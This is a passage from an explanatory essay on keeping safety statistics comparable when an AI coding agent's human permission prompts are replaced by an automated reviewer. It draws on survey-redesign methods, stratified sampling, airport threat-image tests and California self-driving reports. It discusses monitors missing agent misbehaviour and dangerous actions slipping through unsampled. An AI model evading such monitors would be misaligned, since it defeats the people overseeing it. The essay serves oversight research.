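g(t) = g(t−1) + η(t)

where η(t) is a small random change. The more the slope can vary, the less the distant past reveals about where the trend would have gone. Harvey and Durbin used this approach in 1986 to estimate how a seat belt law affected British road casualties.

Budget cuts ended Statistics Netherlands' general survey of living conditions in 2004, and the crime questions moved to a new survey. The office had no money to run the two surveys in parallel. In 2005 the number of reported offences jumped unexpectedly, while the interior ministry had a strong policy to reduce crime. The office used a time series model to separate the discontinuity from real change, for the first time according to van den Brakel and colleagues.

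Questions about social contacts and the environment moved to another new survey at the same time. Interviewers for the new survey telephoned people from September to November, whereas those for the old one had visited people at home throughout the year. *Intervention Analysis with State-Space Models to Estimate Discontinuities* (van den Brakel and Roels, 2010) used eight annual figures from the old survey and three from the new one to estimate the effect of the redesign. It estimated that the redesign had raised the measured share of people in contact with their neighbours at least once a week by 4.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.9.

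The office's estimates changed as data arrived. With two years of data from the new survey, the redesign seemed to have raised the share of people who always separate their chemical waste by 4.3 points. A third year of data lowered that estimate to 3.1 points. The office decided to fix its estimates after the third year, so users had to wait until then for final figures. It also adjusted the new results to the old level because it considered the home interviews more accurate.

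van den Brakel and Roels tested the method on simulated series, 10,000 at a time. The average estimate was close to the true value even with only 11 observations. Making the series four times as long reduced the standard error by less than a fifth for two of the three discontinuities they simulated, because most of the information lies near the change. It halved the error for the third, which had a trend with a constant slope, so that distant observations still helped. In a second simulation the true discontinuity was 4.5 points, and the model they preferred gave 4.3 on average with a standard error of 1.2. A single estimate could easily be 2 points out.

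For a developer, this means that years of old refusal data may add little to a few stable months on each side of the change. The simulations also don't test the method's main assumption, that no sudden real change happened at the moment of the redesign, because none of the simulated series contained such a change.

The 2010 redesign of the Dutch labour force survey allowed a harder test, because Statistics Netherlands ran the old and new versions of the first interview side by side for six months. van den Brakel and Krieg (2015), in *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities*, compared that parallel run with what the model would have estimated without it. The figures are the redesign's effect on the number of unemployed people, with standard errors in brackets:

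| | Parallel run | Time series model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +55,000 (17,000) | +36,000 (12,000) |
| Men aged 15–24 | +19,000 (6,000) | +5,000 (4,000) |
| Men aged 25–44 | −1,000 (9,000) | +17,000 (6,000) |
| Women aged 25–44 | +20,000 (8,000) | +3,000 (5,000) |

The national estimates agree on the direction and roughly on the size, though the parallel run isn't an exact standard because its monthly gaps ranged from 1,000 to 110,000. The subgroup estimates agree less well. The model assigned a substantial increase to men aged 25–44, for whom the parallel run found almost none, and nearly missed the increase for women of the same age. A developer should therefore be cautious about using this method for a single kind of command or customer.

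Part of the national shortfall came from how the model handled repeat interviews. The survey interviews each household five times, and later interviews record less unemployment than the first. The model let that difference drift over time, and the drift absorbed some of the break. When van den Brakel and Krieg held the difference constant, the estimated discontinuity rose by about 7,000. The estimate took about a year to settle, or about six months when the parallel run's results were included. Any part of the break that β doesn't absorb ends up in the trend, so the model alone put unemployment at 452,000, compared with 434,000 under the method the office finally chose.

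Collecting more data after the change doesn't always make up for the lack of a parallel run. In simulations for the Australian labour force survey, van den Brakel and colleagues found that the standard error without a parallel run levelled off at about 1.2%, above the 0.9% the statisticians needed. Even a parallel run with a new sample one fifth of the usual size brought it low enough, but only 18 months after the switch.

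### A new model on the same day

The time series method depends on nothing else happening suddenly at the change. If the agent's real behaviour shifts by J on the day the reviewer changes, the model estimates

β = (b_new − b_old) + J

where the b's are the biases of the two reviewers. A drop of 10 refusals per 1,000 could be −8 from the reviewer and −2 from a better model, or −2 and −8. It could even be −14 from the reviewer and +4 from a model that attempts more dangerous actions. All three produce the same chart. Adding a second variable for the model release doesn't help, because it would be 0 and 1 on exactly the same days as the first.

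In official statistics, a redesign occasionally coincides with another disruption, such as a financial crisis. Coding agents change so often that such coincidences are close to normal. In May 2026, according to the news site gentic.news, Opus 4.8 became the default model on the Max and Team Premium plans on the 28th, and auto mode reached three cloud platforms on the 30th. Cloud customers still had to opt in to auto mode, according to Anthropic's release notes, so the oversight change probably took hold gradually. But someone using Max subscribers as the comparison group for cloud customers that week could have mistaken part of the new model's effect for an effect of auto mode.

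Separating the dates helps, and the gain is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the weekly refusal rate varies around a flat trend with a standard deviation of 1 per 1,000, and the developer has 26 weeks of earlier data. If it changes the reviewer first and releases the model m weeks later, the standard error of the reviewer's effect is

√(1/m + 1/26)

A gap of two weeks gives 0.73, and a gap of eight weeks gives 0.40. With the usual 80% chance of detection, the developer could detect an effect of about 2.1 refusals per 1,000 with the two-week gap, or about 1.1 with the eight-week gap. The gap would need to be longer if the trend is curved or if users adopt a default over several weeks. Each later version of the reviewer also needs its own variable and quiet period.

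A developer with competitors would find it hard to go eight weeks without a new model. An easier option is to keep the old model running under the new reviewer for a small, randomly chosen share of sessions. Comparing the two models under that reviewer gives J, which the developer can subtract from β. The developer could also release the new model to every plan on the same day and stagger only the change of reviewer. The model's effect would then largely cancel in a difference-in-differences, provided both groups take up the new model at the same rate.

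Developers sometimes add a related series to help the statistical model separate a real change from a break in method. For the Dutch labour force survey, this was the number of people registered at the employment office. It moved closely with unemployment but barely changed the estimated discontinuity (33,000 with the series, 36,000 without). The statistical office rejected it because changes in benefit law could shift registrations without any change in unemployment. For an AI agent, a developer might use how often the agent attempts a deletion, regardless of who reviews it. Working time between interruptions would be a particularly bad choice because it jumps when the reviewer changes, and the model would count that jump as a real change in the agent.

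If the reviewer and the model have already changed together, old logs are the best remaining evidence. The old model produced every action in them, so re-scoring them with the new reviewer estimates the effect of changing reviewers without any contribution from the new model. If refusals fell by 10 per 1,000 on the day of the change and re-scoring accounts for 8, the other 2 can be attributed to the new model and to any change in how people and agents work without prompts. This split is approximate because the difference between the two reviewers depends on what the agent attempts. Re-scoring is possible only if somebody kept the logs, including the text of the commands.

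## Can a small sample of human review keep the old series alive?

A developer that hands approval to an automated reviewer could still have people judge a small random sample of the agent's actions, much as Statistics Netherlands kept part of its old crime survey running after the redesign.

There are three main ways to keep a small sample of human review. Under live approval, a random share of sessions stays on the old rules, and users answer every permission prompt themselves. Under double review, users also answer prompts, but the automated reviewer judges the same actions and can block actions the users approve. Under retrospective review, every session runs with the automated reviewer, and people later judge a random sample of logged actions.

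Live approval comes closest to the old method. The same kind of person sees the same prompt and can stop the action, and the agent responds to refusals as it did before. But the developer has to choose between randomising sessions and randomising people. If it picks one session in a hundred, the people in the sample spend the rest of their time in auto mode and come to the prompts rested. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused far more of the dangerous commands early in a session than late, so rested users would probably refuse more than the old users did. Keeping one user in a hundred on manual approval for months would preserve old habits better, including approval fatigue, though some of those users would start bypassing prompts.

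The sample's precision depends on the number of prompts, not on their share of the total. Estimating a refusal rate of 3% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 12,400 prompts, and more if refusals cluster among certain users. In an illustrative count from OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval. At that rate, 12,400 prompts would come from about 172,000 actions. For a product with 100 million actions a month, that is under 0.2% of the monthly total.

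In double review, the user and the automated reviewer both judge every prompt, so the automated reviewer's protection stays in place. The user should answer first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such "pre-commitment" because people who see a machine's recommendation before forming their own view tend to anchor on it. Even then, users who know that a model is checking the same command have less reason to read it carefully. As with re-scored logs, the comparison with manual sessions is valid only up to the first action that the user approved and the automated reviewer blocked.

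### Why looking back is a new method

Retrospective reviewers can spend ten minutes on a command that the user judged in two seconds, which should raise sensitivity. They may also know the outcome, which can make a reckless deletion look harmless because the folder was empty, or a sensible one look reckless because it went wrong. A user who refuses a command has to deal with a stalled agent, but reviewers can't stop the command and lose nothing by calling a borderline action dangerous. They are usually unfamiliar with the project and may not know what the user wanted.

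*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that each position a person can take gives them different information and a different workload. Its example is a user who approves a high-level plan and so can't catch an error in the details of one command.

An experiment with AI supervisors suggests that the difference can be large. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had models examine an agent's work in a simulated back office for an online shop. In one condition, the model saw a complete run, knew it had failed, and could replace any one action. In the other, it watched the run unfold without knowing how it would end, and could replace one action just before an irreversible step. The score was the improvement in the agent's success rate when it continued from the corrected action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of the five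 live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower live than afterwards on the same runs. Part of that gap may exist because the live supervisors had fewer points at which they could act, and people may differ from models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who judges old logs well would have refused the same commands at the time.

Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer missed 17% of the 52 real misbehaviours in its test set, which mixes actions an employee refused on the spot with actions flagged afterwards. If the actions flagged afterwards are harder to recognise, a different mix would give a different miss rate with the same reviewer.

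Retrospective review therefore can't continue the old refusal rate, but it can start a new series that includes the period before the switch, since people can judge old logs in the same way. The same reviewers should see old and new actions in random order, without knowing which are which or what happened next. Hiding the outcome also means reviewers judge blocked and completed actions on the same kind of information, because a blocked action has no outcome.

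### Counting rare dangers

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000,000 actions in a month and the automated reviewer flags 5,000 of them. A simple random sample of 5,000 actions would include only about 25 flagged ones. A stratified sample instead draws separately from the flagged and unflagged groups, so the developer can look much harder at the flagged actions. To estimate the total number of dangerous actions, it scales up each group's result and adds them:

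D = N₁ × (d₁ / n₁) + N₂ × (d₂ / n₂)

For each group, N is the number of actions, n the number that people reviewed, and d the number they judged dangerous.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Judged dangerous | 200 | 2 | 202 |
| Share judged dangerous | 20% | 0.05% | |
| **Estimated dangerous actions** | **1,000** | **about 500** | **about 1,500** |
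| Standard error | 63 | 352 | about 360 |

With p for the share judged dangerous, each group's standard error is

N × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the total's is the square root of the sum of their squares. The unflagged group contributes 97% of the variance, even though it received four times as many reviews. Each dangerous action found there stands for about 249 others, so the estimate would drop by 249 if a reviewer changed their mind about one command.

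The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from about 800 to 2,200, but it is unreliable with only two events. An exact calculation for the unflagged group alone gives between 60 and 1,800 dangerous actions. The automated reviewer's estimated sensitivity in this example is about 67% (1,000 out of 1,500), but given that range, it could be anywhere from 36% to 94%.

Even the best split of the 5,000 reviews between the two groups only reduces the standard error from about 360 to 340. Dividing the unflagged group further can help much more. Suppose the automated reviewer gives each action a risk score, and 450 of the 500 missed dangers are among the 45,000 unflagged actions with the highest scores. Reviewing 2,000 of these 45,000 actions and 2,000 of the other unflagged actions would reduce the standard error to about 190 without any extra reviews.

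The score only decides how often people look at each kind of action. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which groups AI outputs by how confident the model was in them, notes that the estimate is valid because of random sampling within each group and correct weighting. A worse score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The developer can therefore retrain the automated reviewer without breaking a long series, provided the people keep judging in the same way.

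Pinterest has used this approach every day for over a year to measure how often its users see content that violates its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Pinterest samples content at random but gives riskier and more widely viewed items a higher chance of selection, then corrects the estimate for those unequal chances. Favoring these items increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, making the risk score much worse widened the confidence interval by up to 63% but left the bias below 0.3% of the true value. Relying too heavily on the score backfired because a few unlikely selections then had very large weights.

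Pinterest's measure correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. A developer's sampled count of dangerous actions may also correlate only weakly with the refusals that users used to make.

Hand-picked audits can't replace the random sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives auditors broad discretion to pick important or suspicious work, but recommends choosing a portion at random or by strata so that trends are meaningful. Otherwise the measured rate of problems would rise whenever auditors got better at finding them.

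A random sample can also include too few of the cases that matter most. If 2% of actions touch production systems, 5,000 random reviews include about 100 of them. *ProxyGuard* (2026), which studies audits of data releases, calculates that finding 500 cases from a group that makes up 2% of the population may require screening about 25,000 records. A developer can usually search its logs for production commands easily, so it should sample them as a separate group from the start.

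### Letting a model label the rest

A developer could also have a model label all 1,000,000 actions and use people to correct it. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

θ = (average of f over all actions) − (average of f − Y over the reviewed actions)

Here f is the model's label and Y is the person's, each 1 for dangerous and 0 for harmless. The first average needs no human review but is biased, and the second estimates the bias. Survey statisticians have long called this version the difference estimator.

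If we use the flags from the last example as the model's labels, the model labels 0.5% of all actions dangerous. In a random sample of 5,000 actions, it would flag about 25, while people would judge about 7 or 8 dangerous, so the model's rate is on average 0.35 percentage points too high. Subtracting that from 0.5% gives an estimate of 0.15%, or 1,500 of the million actions.

The estimate's standard error is

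√(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

where n is the number of reviewed actions and N the number of all actions. The second term is tiny when N is a million, so the precision depends on how often the model and the person disagree. These flags disagree with people too often to help, and using them is worse than ignoring them. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this problem by giving the model's labels a weight λ between ignoring them and trusting them fully. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the model is.

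The table below shows the standard error of the estimate of 1,500 dangerous actions for different ways of using 5,000 human reviews. The "better model" is hypothetical and finds 1,350 of the 1,500 while wrongly marking 300 harmless actions as dangerous.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human labels only | 550 |
| Random sample, correcting the flags | 950 |
| Random sample, correcting the flags with the best λ | 510 |
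| Stratified sample, human labels only | 360 |
| Random sample, correcting the better model | 300 |

A developer with only crude flags should therefore stratify. One with a good model can both stratify and use the model's labels. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) expect this combination to help most where the model's accuracy differs between groups, for instance if it labels test runs almost perfectly but deployments poorly.

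The correction is valid only if people label a random sample of the same actions that the model labels. Some actions can be more likely to be selected than others, if the developer knows the chances and corrects for them. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that when whether a label is missing depends on what it would have been, every method they tested is biased, including averaging the human labels. This may happen when companies refuse to share logs, if their agents do riskier work than others, and more reviews from other customers would not fix it.

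Song and colleagues also warn against "double-dipping", or training the model on the same labels that later correct it. The model then looks more accurate than it is, and the confidence interval is too narrow. An AI developer would be tempted to do this because it needs confirmed examples of missed dangers to improve its automated reviewer. To avoid the problem, it could publish each month's figure before training on that month's labels, and draw a fresh sample for the next month.

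Anthropic had a model grade flagged production sessions but did not publish a human correction or a comparable sample of unflagged sessions. In the example above, a developer that looked only at flagged actions would miss a third of the dangerous ones and nearly all of the uncertainty.

### When the sample finds nothing

With 500 dangerous actions among 995,000, a sample of 4,000 has about a 13% chance of including none. If that happens, the formula would give a total of 1,000 dangerous actions with a standard error of 63. This estimate looks far more precise than the result in the table but is much further from the truth.

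The right calculation asks how high the rate could be without making a clean sample implausible. If a share p of actions is dangerous, the chance of n clean reviews in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3 / n

as an upper bound with 95% confidence. For 4,000 clean reviews the bound is 0.075%, so there could still be up to about 750 dangerous actions among the unflagged ones. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean reviews. If one of them turns out to be dangerous, it needs about 47,000.

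Small tests of agents have the same limit. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on business tasks and recorded whether they did damage. For tasks with no damage in 8 runs, the 95% interval for the damage rate reached 37%, and for those with none in 16 runs it reached 21%. (These intervals are two-sided, so the rule is closer to 3.7/n, and both rules are rough for samples this small.) On one task the agent did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, about a third of sets of 8 runs would show no damage.

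Even methods that choose which action to review next have difficulty with small samples. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to pick the next case for people to label and adjusts the estimate for the model's choices. Its original variance formula sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow when few labels were available, so the paper adds a correction. The better model in the table above poses a similar problem because it would disagree with people about only two or three of the 5,000 reviewed actions, too few to estimate its disagreement rate well.

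Mistakes by the reviewers also matter more when danger is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content will make about half of its detections false. In the stratified example, reviewers who misjudge one harmless action in 2,000 would produce two "dangerous" unflagged actions out of 4,000 even if none were dangerous. Getting a second and third opinion on every such finding takes little work because there are so few of them. Dangers that the first reviewer missed are harder to find, since nobody knows which of the other 3,998 actions to check again.

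### Fake threats at the airport

A sample of human judgements keeps a series comparable only if the reviewers stay equally good at judging. Airports have measured this in their screeners for decades with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report the threat, the system reveals that it was fake. Otherwise, the system records a miss. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment apply the same idea, but threat image projection tests people continuously while they do their actual jobs.

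In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more fake threats also found more real ones. For each standard deviation increase in the fake-threat score, the odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half. But screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the fake threats, so the score overstated how many real threats they would catch. One reason may be that some fake images look artificial.

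The scores also rose over the four years. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced only about 10% of them each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. A developer that reused the same fifty dangerous commands for years would face the same problem. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of items that represent what screeners need to find. A developer could also hold back some commands and introduce them at planned intervals. If people do equally well on old and new commands, familiarity probably doesn't explain the trend.

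As scores approached the maximum, it became harder to tell screeners apart. In the first half-year, about 93 fake threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year, it took 189. A developer mostly needs the average for all reviewers, which is easier to get. About 500 seeded commands would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 13.6% to within 3 percentage points. Detecting a fall from 13.6% to 10% would take about 1,250 commands in each period.

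The airport data also lacked a reliable measure of false alarms. The system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags contained oversized liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out. Refusals of safe commands pose the same problem for coding agents. Some airport systems measure false alarms by inserting complete images of harmless bags, and a developer could do the same with harmless commands.

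The tests can also change the behaviour they measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and airports use fake threats partly to counteract this, by making threats more common and giving immediate feedback. The airport in the study aimed to put a fake threat in 2.9% of bags. Seeding dangerous commands that often would probably make users more careful, which is good for safety but would break the series again. To measure that effect, a developer could randomly give some users many seeded commands and others very few, and tell nobody the result until later.

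Seeded tests can also show when people need a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of data from such tests in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Retrospective reviewers reading hundreds of logs in a row could tire just as quickly, and seeding their queue would show whether they do.

### Labour, privacy and protection

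At an assumed two minutes each, 5,000 retrospective reviews take about 170 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. The 30,000 clean reviews needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 take 1,000 hours. With the smaller sample, the standard error is 360 in each of two months, so the number of dangerous actions would have to roughly double before the developer could expect to notice. Pinterest can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%, but it labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area and has a model do most of the labelling.

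Live approval needs no extra staff because users do the approving. According to Anthropic, Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). If auto mode caused all of that increase, live approval would reduce its users' output by a fifth. The true reduction is probably smaller, because people who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive.

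Live approval and double review protect privacy better because users see only their own commands. In retrospective review, someone else reads those commands and enough of the session to understand them. A company that won't allow this could have its own staff review a random sample and send the developer only the counts in each group, which are all the stratified formula requires. Its reviewers would have to use the same instructions and seeded tests as everyone else. Seeded tests also raise a privacy problem for the reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues call such monitoring a form of workplace surveillance because employers can reuse the results to evaluate performance. Reviewers may then try to improve their scores instead of their reviewing. Publishing only group averages would reduce both risks.

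A small sample doesn't preserve much reviewing skill either. Someone who runs ten sessions a week and is asked to approve actions live in one of every hundred would practise about once every ten weeks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people regularly do the underlying task without AI help, so that they still understand the work well enough to judge it. A developer could rely on a smaller, permanent group of reviewers who practise often, but they would become experts and no longer represent ordinary users.

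The earlier figures allow an estimate of the lost protection. Live approval of 172,000 actions would measure the refusal rate to within about 0.3 points. At 1,500 dangerous actions per million, about 258 of those actions would be dangerous. People as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop 35 of them, while auto mode would stop 230. The developer would therefore allow nearly 200 more dangerous actions to obtain a refusal rate that is a poor measure of danger. Real users may be more careful than the testers, and those who choose manual approval have accepted the risk, but randomly assigned users haven't.

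Excluding production systems from the sample would reduce the harm but also remove the actions that matter most. Double review avoids this trade-off because the automated reviewer still enforces its verdicts. It is the better choice for a limited period around the switch, when the developer needs to know what users would have refused. After that, retrospective review costs less and measures danger more directly, although it does not continue the old refusal rate.

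## How can harms be counted when nobody is there to prevent them?

A developer with no refusals left to count could instead count damage, such as deleted branches, leaked credentials and broken deployments. Damage matters more than refusals, and it still happens when nobody is watching. But damage counts from before and after human monitoring ends aren't comparable either, because the person monitoring used to prevent some of the damage.

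Suppose a company tests a self-driving car for a million miles with a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel and takes over when something looks wrong. The driver takes over 100 times, and three crashes happen anyway. Ten of the takeovers prevent a crash, and in the other 90 the car would have recovered by itself. The company then removes the driver and runs the same car on the same roads for another million miles, with no takeovers and 13 crashes. Although the car hasn't changed, the drop in takeovers would make it look perfect, and the rise in crashes would make it look about four times as dangerous.

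The two periods are linked by

crashes without a driver = crashes with a driver + q × takeovers

where q is the share of takeovers that prevented a crash. The company knows the 3 and the 100 but not q, since a prevented crash and a pointless takeover leave the same entry in the log. Before removing the driver, it could expect anything from 3 crashes to 103. (The formula also ignores crashes that takeovers cause, as when a driver brakes suddenly and another car hits them from behind.)

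Nobody can observe what would have happened without an intervention. Machine learning researchers call a version of this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for the cases that a decision-maker let through. In the usual example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if the judge releases them, so researchers can't learn much from released defendants about those kept in jail, who were probably riskier. Permission prompts create the same gap, because only approved commands have results.

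One partial remedy is to compare strict decision-makers with lenient ones. Suppose the company assigns its safety drivers to routes at random. Per million miles, the cautious half take over 120 times and have 2 crashes, while the relaxed half take over 80 times and have 5. The 40 situations in which only cautious drivers would take over led to 3 extra crashes, so q for those borderline cases is about 7.5%. It is probably higher for the 80 situations in which even relaxed drivers took over, but this comparison can't measure it. The method is harder to use with coding agents, because users approve actions on their own projects instead of being assigned to projects at random.

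### California's disengagement reports

California collected the best-known data on human takeovers. From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars there had to report each year how often the automated mode disengaged because the technology failed or because the driver had to take control for safety. Journalists and investors divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and treated the result as a score.

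Most disengagements depended on a person's judgement. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) cites an analysis of 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 in which human drivers initiated 75%, and another covering 2022 and 2023 in which they initiated 86%. Disengagements fell over the years even as companies drove further. Better technology may explain the drop, but the paper concludes that inconsistent reporting makes the counts an unreliable measure of progress.

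Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, explained some of the inconsistency in the 2022 4brad article *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*. Companies told their drivers to take over at any hint of danger, so many takeovers were unnecessary. Some companies then tried to separate out the necessary ones, and others may not have. Companies also chose which internal software warnings were serious enough to make the car hand over control. A company could therefore improve its score by changing a software threshold or how it classified events.

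Even one company's figures could have a series break. Waymo's miles per disengagement dropped sharply in the year Templeton discussed. Waymo attributed the drop to a new vehicle platform, but it was also moving its testing from Silicon Valley to San Francisco's more difficult streets, and Templeton could not separate the two effects.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies, but people still use them that way. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, treated an increase in Nuro's disengagements from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025 as a bad sign for a planned robotaxi. That may be right, but the count would also rise if Nuro had driven further, chosen harder routes or told its drivers to be more careful.

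Publishing a score can also change how drivers behave. In a HackerNoon article, a Starsky Robotics insider gives an example from the company, which was developing self-driving trucks. Starsky displayed miles per disengagement on an office board, and managers made clear that investors cared about the number. It improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer rode in a truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had stopped taking over when no other traffic was at risk, believing that this helped the company.

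The driver's restraint supplied some of the missing outcomes by letting the company see what the truck did when nobody corrected it. But those outcomes came only from empty roads, where a mistake was least likely to hurt anyone. A coding agent's users could distort a refusal series in the same way if their employer published a ranking of how often each of them interrupted the agent.

### The miles that left the report

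The denominator of the California series had a break of its own. Reported test mileage halved between 2023 and 2024. The figures come from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and each reporting year runs from December to November:

| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
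|---|---|---|---|
| Test miles with a safety driver | 5,801,069 | 3,945,171 | −32% |
| Driverless test miles | 3,267,792 | 552,895 | −83% |
| **Total** | **9,068,861** | **4,498,066** | **−50%** |

Self-driving cars hadn't become rarer. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) attributes the fall to Waymo's shift from testing to deployment, the stage at which a company may offer its service commercially. Disengagement reports covered only miles driven under testing permits. Another likely cause is that Cruise, the other large operator in San Francisco, lost its driverless permits in late 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian.

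Waymo's mileage supports the first explanation. According to the company's published figures, its driverless cars covered about 2.6 million miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2023 and 18.5 million in 2024. All companies together reported only about 0.55 million driverless test miles in California for roughly the same year, so at least 97% of Waymo's driverless miles there must have fallen outside the report. The state's record of takeovers and failures was shrinking while Waymo's driverless mileage in those two cities grew sevenfold.

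Test mileage passed 9 million again in the year to November 2025. Someone who saw only the totals for 2023 and 2025 might think little had changed.

### What the current rules count

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and dropped disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* accepts the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine or precautionary and have little to do with safety.

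The replacement requirement for cars with a safety driver is narrower. A company must report each takeover that responds to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", which the department defines as a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. This excludes takeovers made for a coffee break or out of excess caution, but it leaves much to the company's interpretation. If the software is running normally but misjudges a cyclist and the driver swerves, the company has to decide whether the misjudgement was a malfunction.

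Companies testing without a driver instead report immobilisations, when a car stops and needs manual help. The department notes that both kinds of report cover situations where the system stops driving. The same software fault can therefore appear in one series while a driver is present and in the other after the driver has gone. Adding the two series together would still leave a break at the point where the driver is removed, because an alert driver often takes over before the car gets stuck.

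Hard braking is more promising as a continuous measure. Under the text published by the California DMV, a company must report whenever the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Sensors can detect this with or without a driver. But the count misses cases where a driver brakes before the system does and cases where the car fails to brake for a pedestrian.

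The rules also make a kind of parallel run possible. A company must keep its permit for testing with a driver for as long as it tests without one, and must report its monthly mileage under each permit separately. If it drives similar routes under both permits in the same month, an analyst can compare hard braking per mile with and without a driver. The routes must be similar because companies tend to keep safety drivers for the places where they trust the car least.

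Deployment was the largest gap in the old system. The department's February proposal extended reporting of mileage, system failures and immobilisations to deployed cars. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes the adopted duties as depending on the permit type and whether the vehicle needs a driver. The new monthly series start 120 days after the rules take effect, and the state did not require companies to recalculate old disengagements under the new definitions.

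### Replaying a takeover

Waymo tried to supply the missing outcomes by simulation. In its study of more than 6 million miles in Arizona, the company rebuilt the scenes of takeovers from the cars' recordings, removed the driver's action and let the automated system continue. If the simulated car then touched something, Waymo counted it as a collision the driver had prevented. The total of real and simulated collisions estimates how many collisions the cars would have had without drivers taking over, which is the left side of the formula above.

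The method assumes that the simulated system behaves like the real one and that other people on the road behave as the model predicts. The recording helps only up to the takeover, because after that the simulated car moves differently from the real one. A cyclist in the recording may have carried on because the safety driver braked, and nobody knows whether she would have stopped if he had not braked. The earlier the driver took over, the more of the scene the simulator has to generate.

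Small simulator errors matter because few takeovers prevent a crash. Suppose 10 of 1,000 takeovers prevented one. If the simulator identifies 9 of them and wrongly predicts a crash in 1% of the other 990, the count will be about 19, nearly twice the true number. Waymo also judged fault itself and, according to Templeton, concluded that its cars were not at fault in any of the real or simulated collisions.

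California's new rules require a company to report every relevant system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so it can't leave one out because a simulator predicted no harm. Publishing the raw count of failures together with the simulated outcomes would be more informative than publishing either alone.

People can also judge counterfactuals by reading the logs. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, tested a research van running open-source driving software over 236 kilometres near Munich. The safety driver or a remote operator took control 30 times. An expert reviewed the van's data from before each takeover and assigned it to one of five categories. Each category implies a different record if nobody had been there to take over:

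| Category | What would probably have happened | Record without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | A crash, or leaving the road | Crash report |
| Precautionary | The van misbehaves briefly, then recovers | None |
| Regulatory violation | The van breaks a traffic rule without immediate danger | A police notice, if an officer sees it |
| Operational deadlock | The van stops safely and can't continue | Immobilisation |
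| False positive | Normal driving | None |

The expert found that six of the 30 takeovers came from excess caution and that the van had done nothing wrong in those cases. That is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 39%. This figure is a single expert's judgement about a prototype, so other companies shouldn't use it to discount their own takeovers. The categories are more useful than the percentage because they show why one series of takeovers can't be converted into one series of incidents.

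Replaying is easier for a coding agent in one respect, since a developer can run a refused command in a copy of the repository and see whether it deletes anything important. But this test wouldn't show whether a colleague would have restored the files within a minute or a customer would have lost a day's work. It also wouldn't show what the agent would have done next, which might have included undoing the mistake.

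### Putting crashes on one scale

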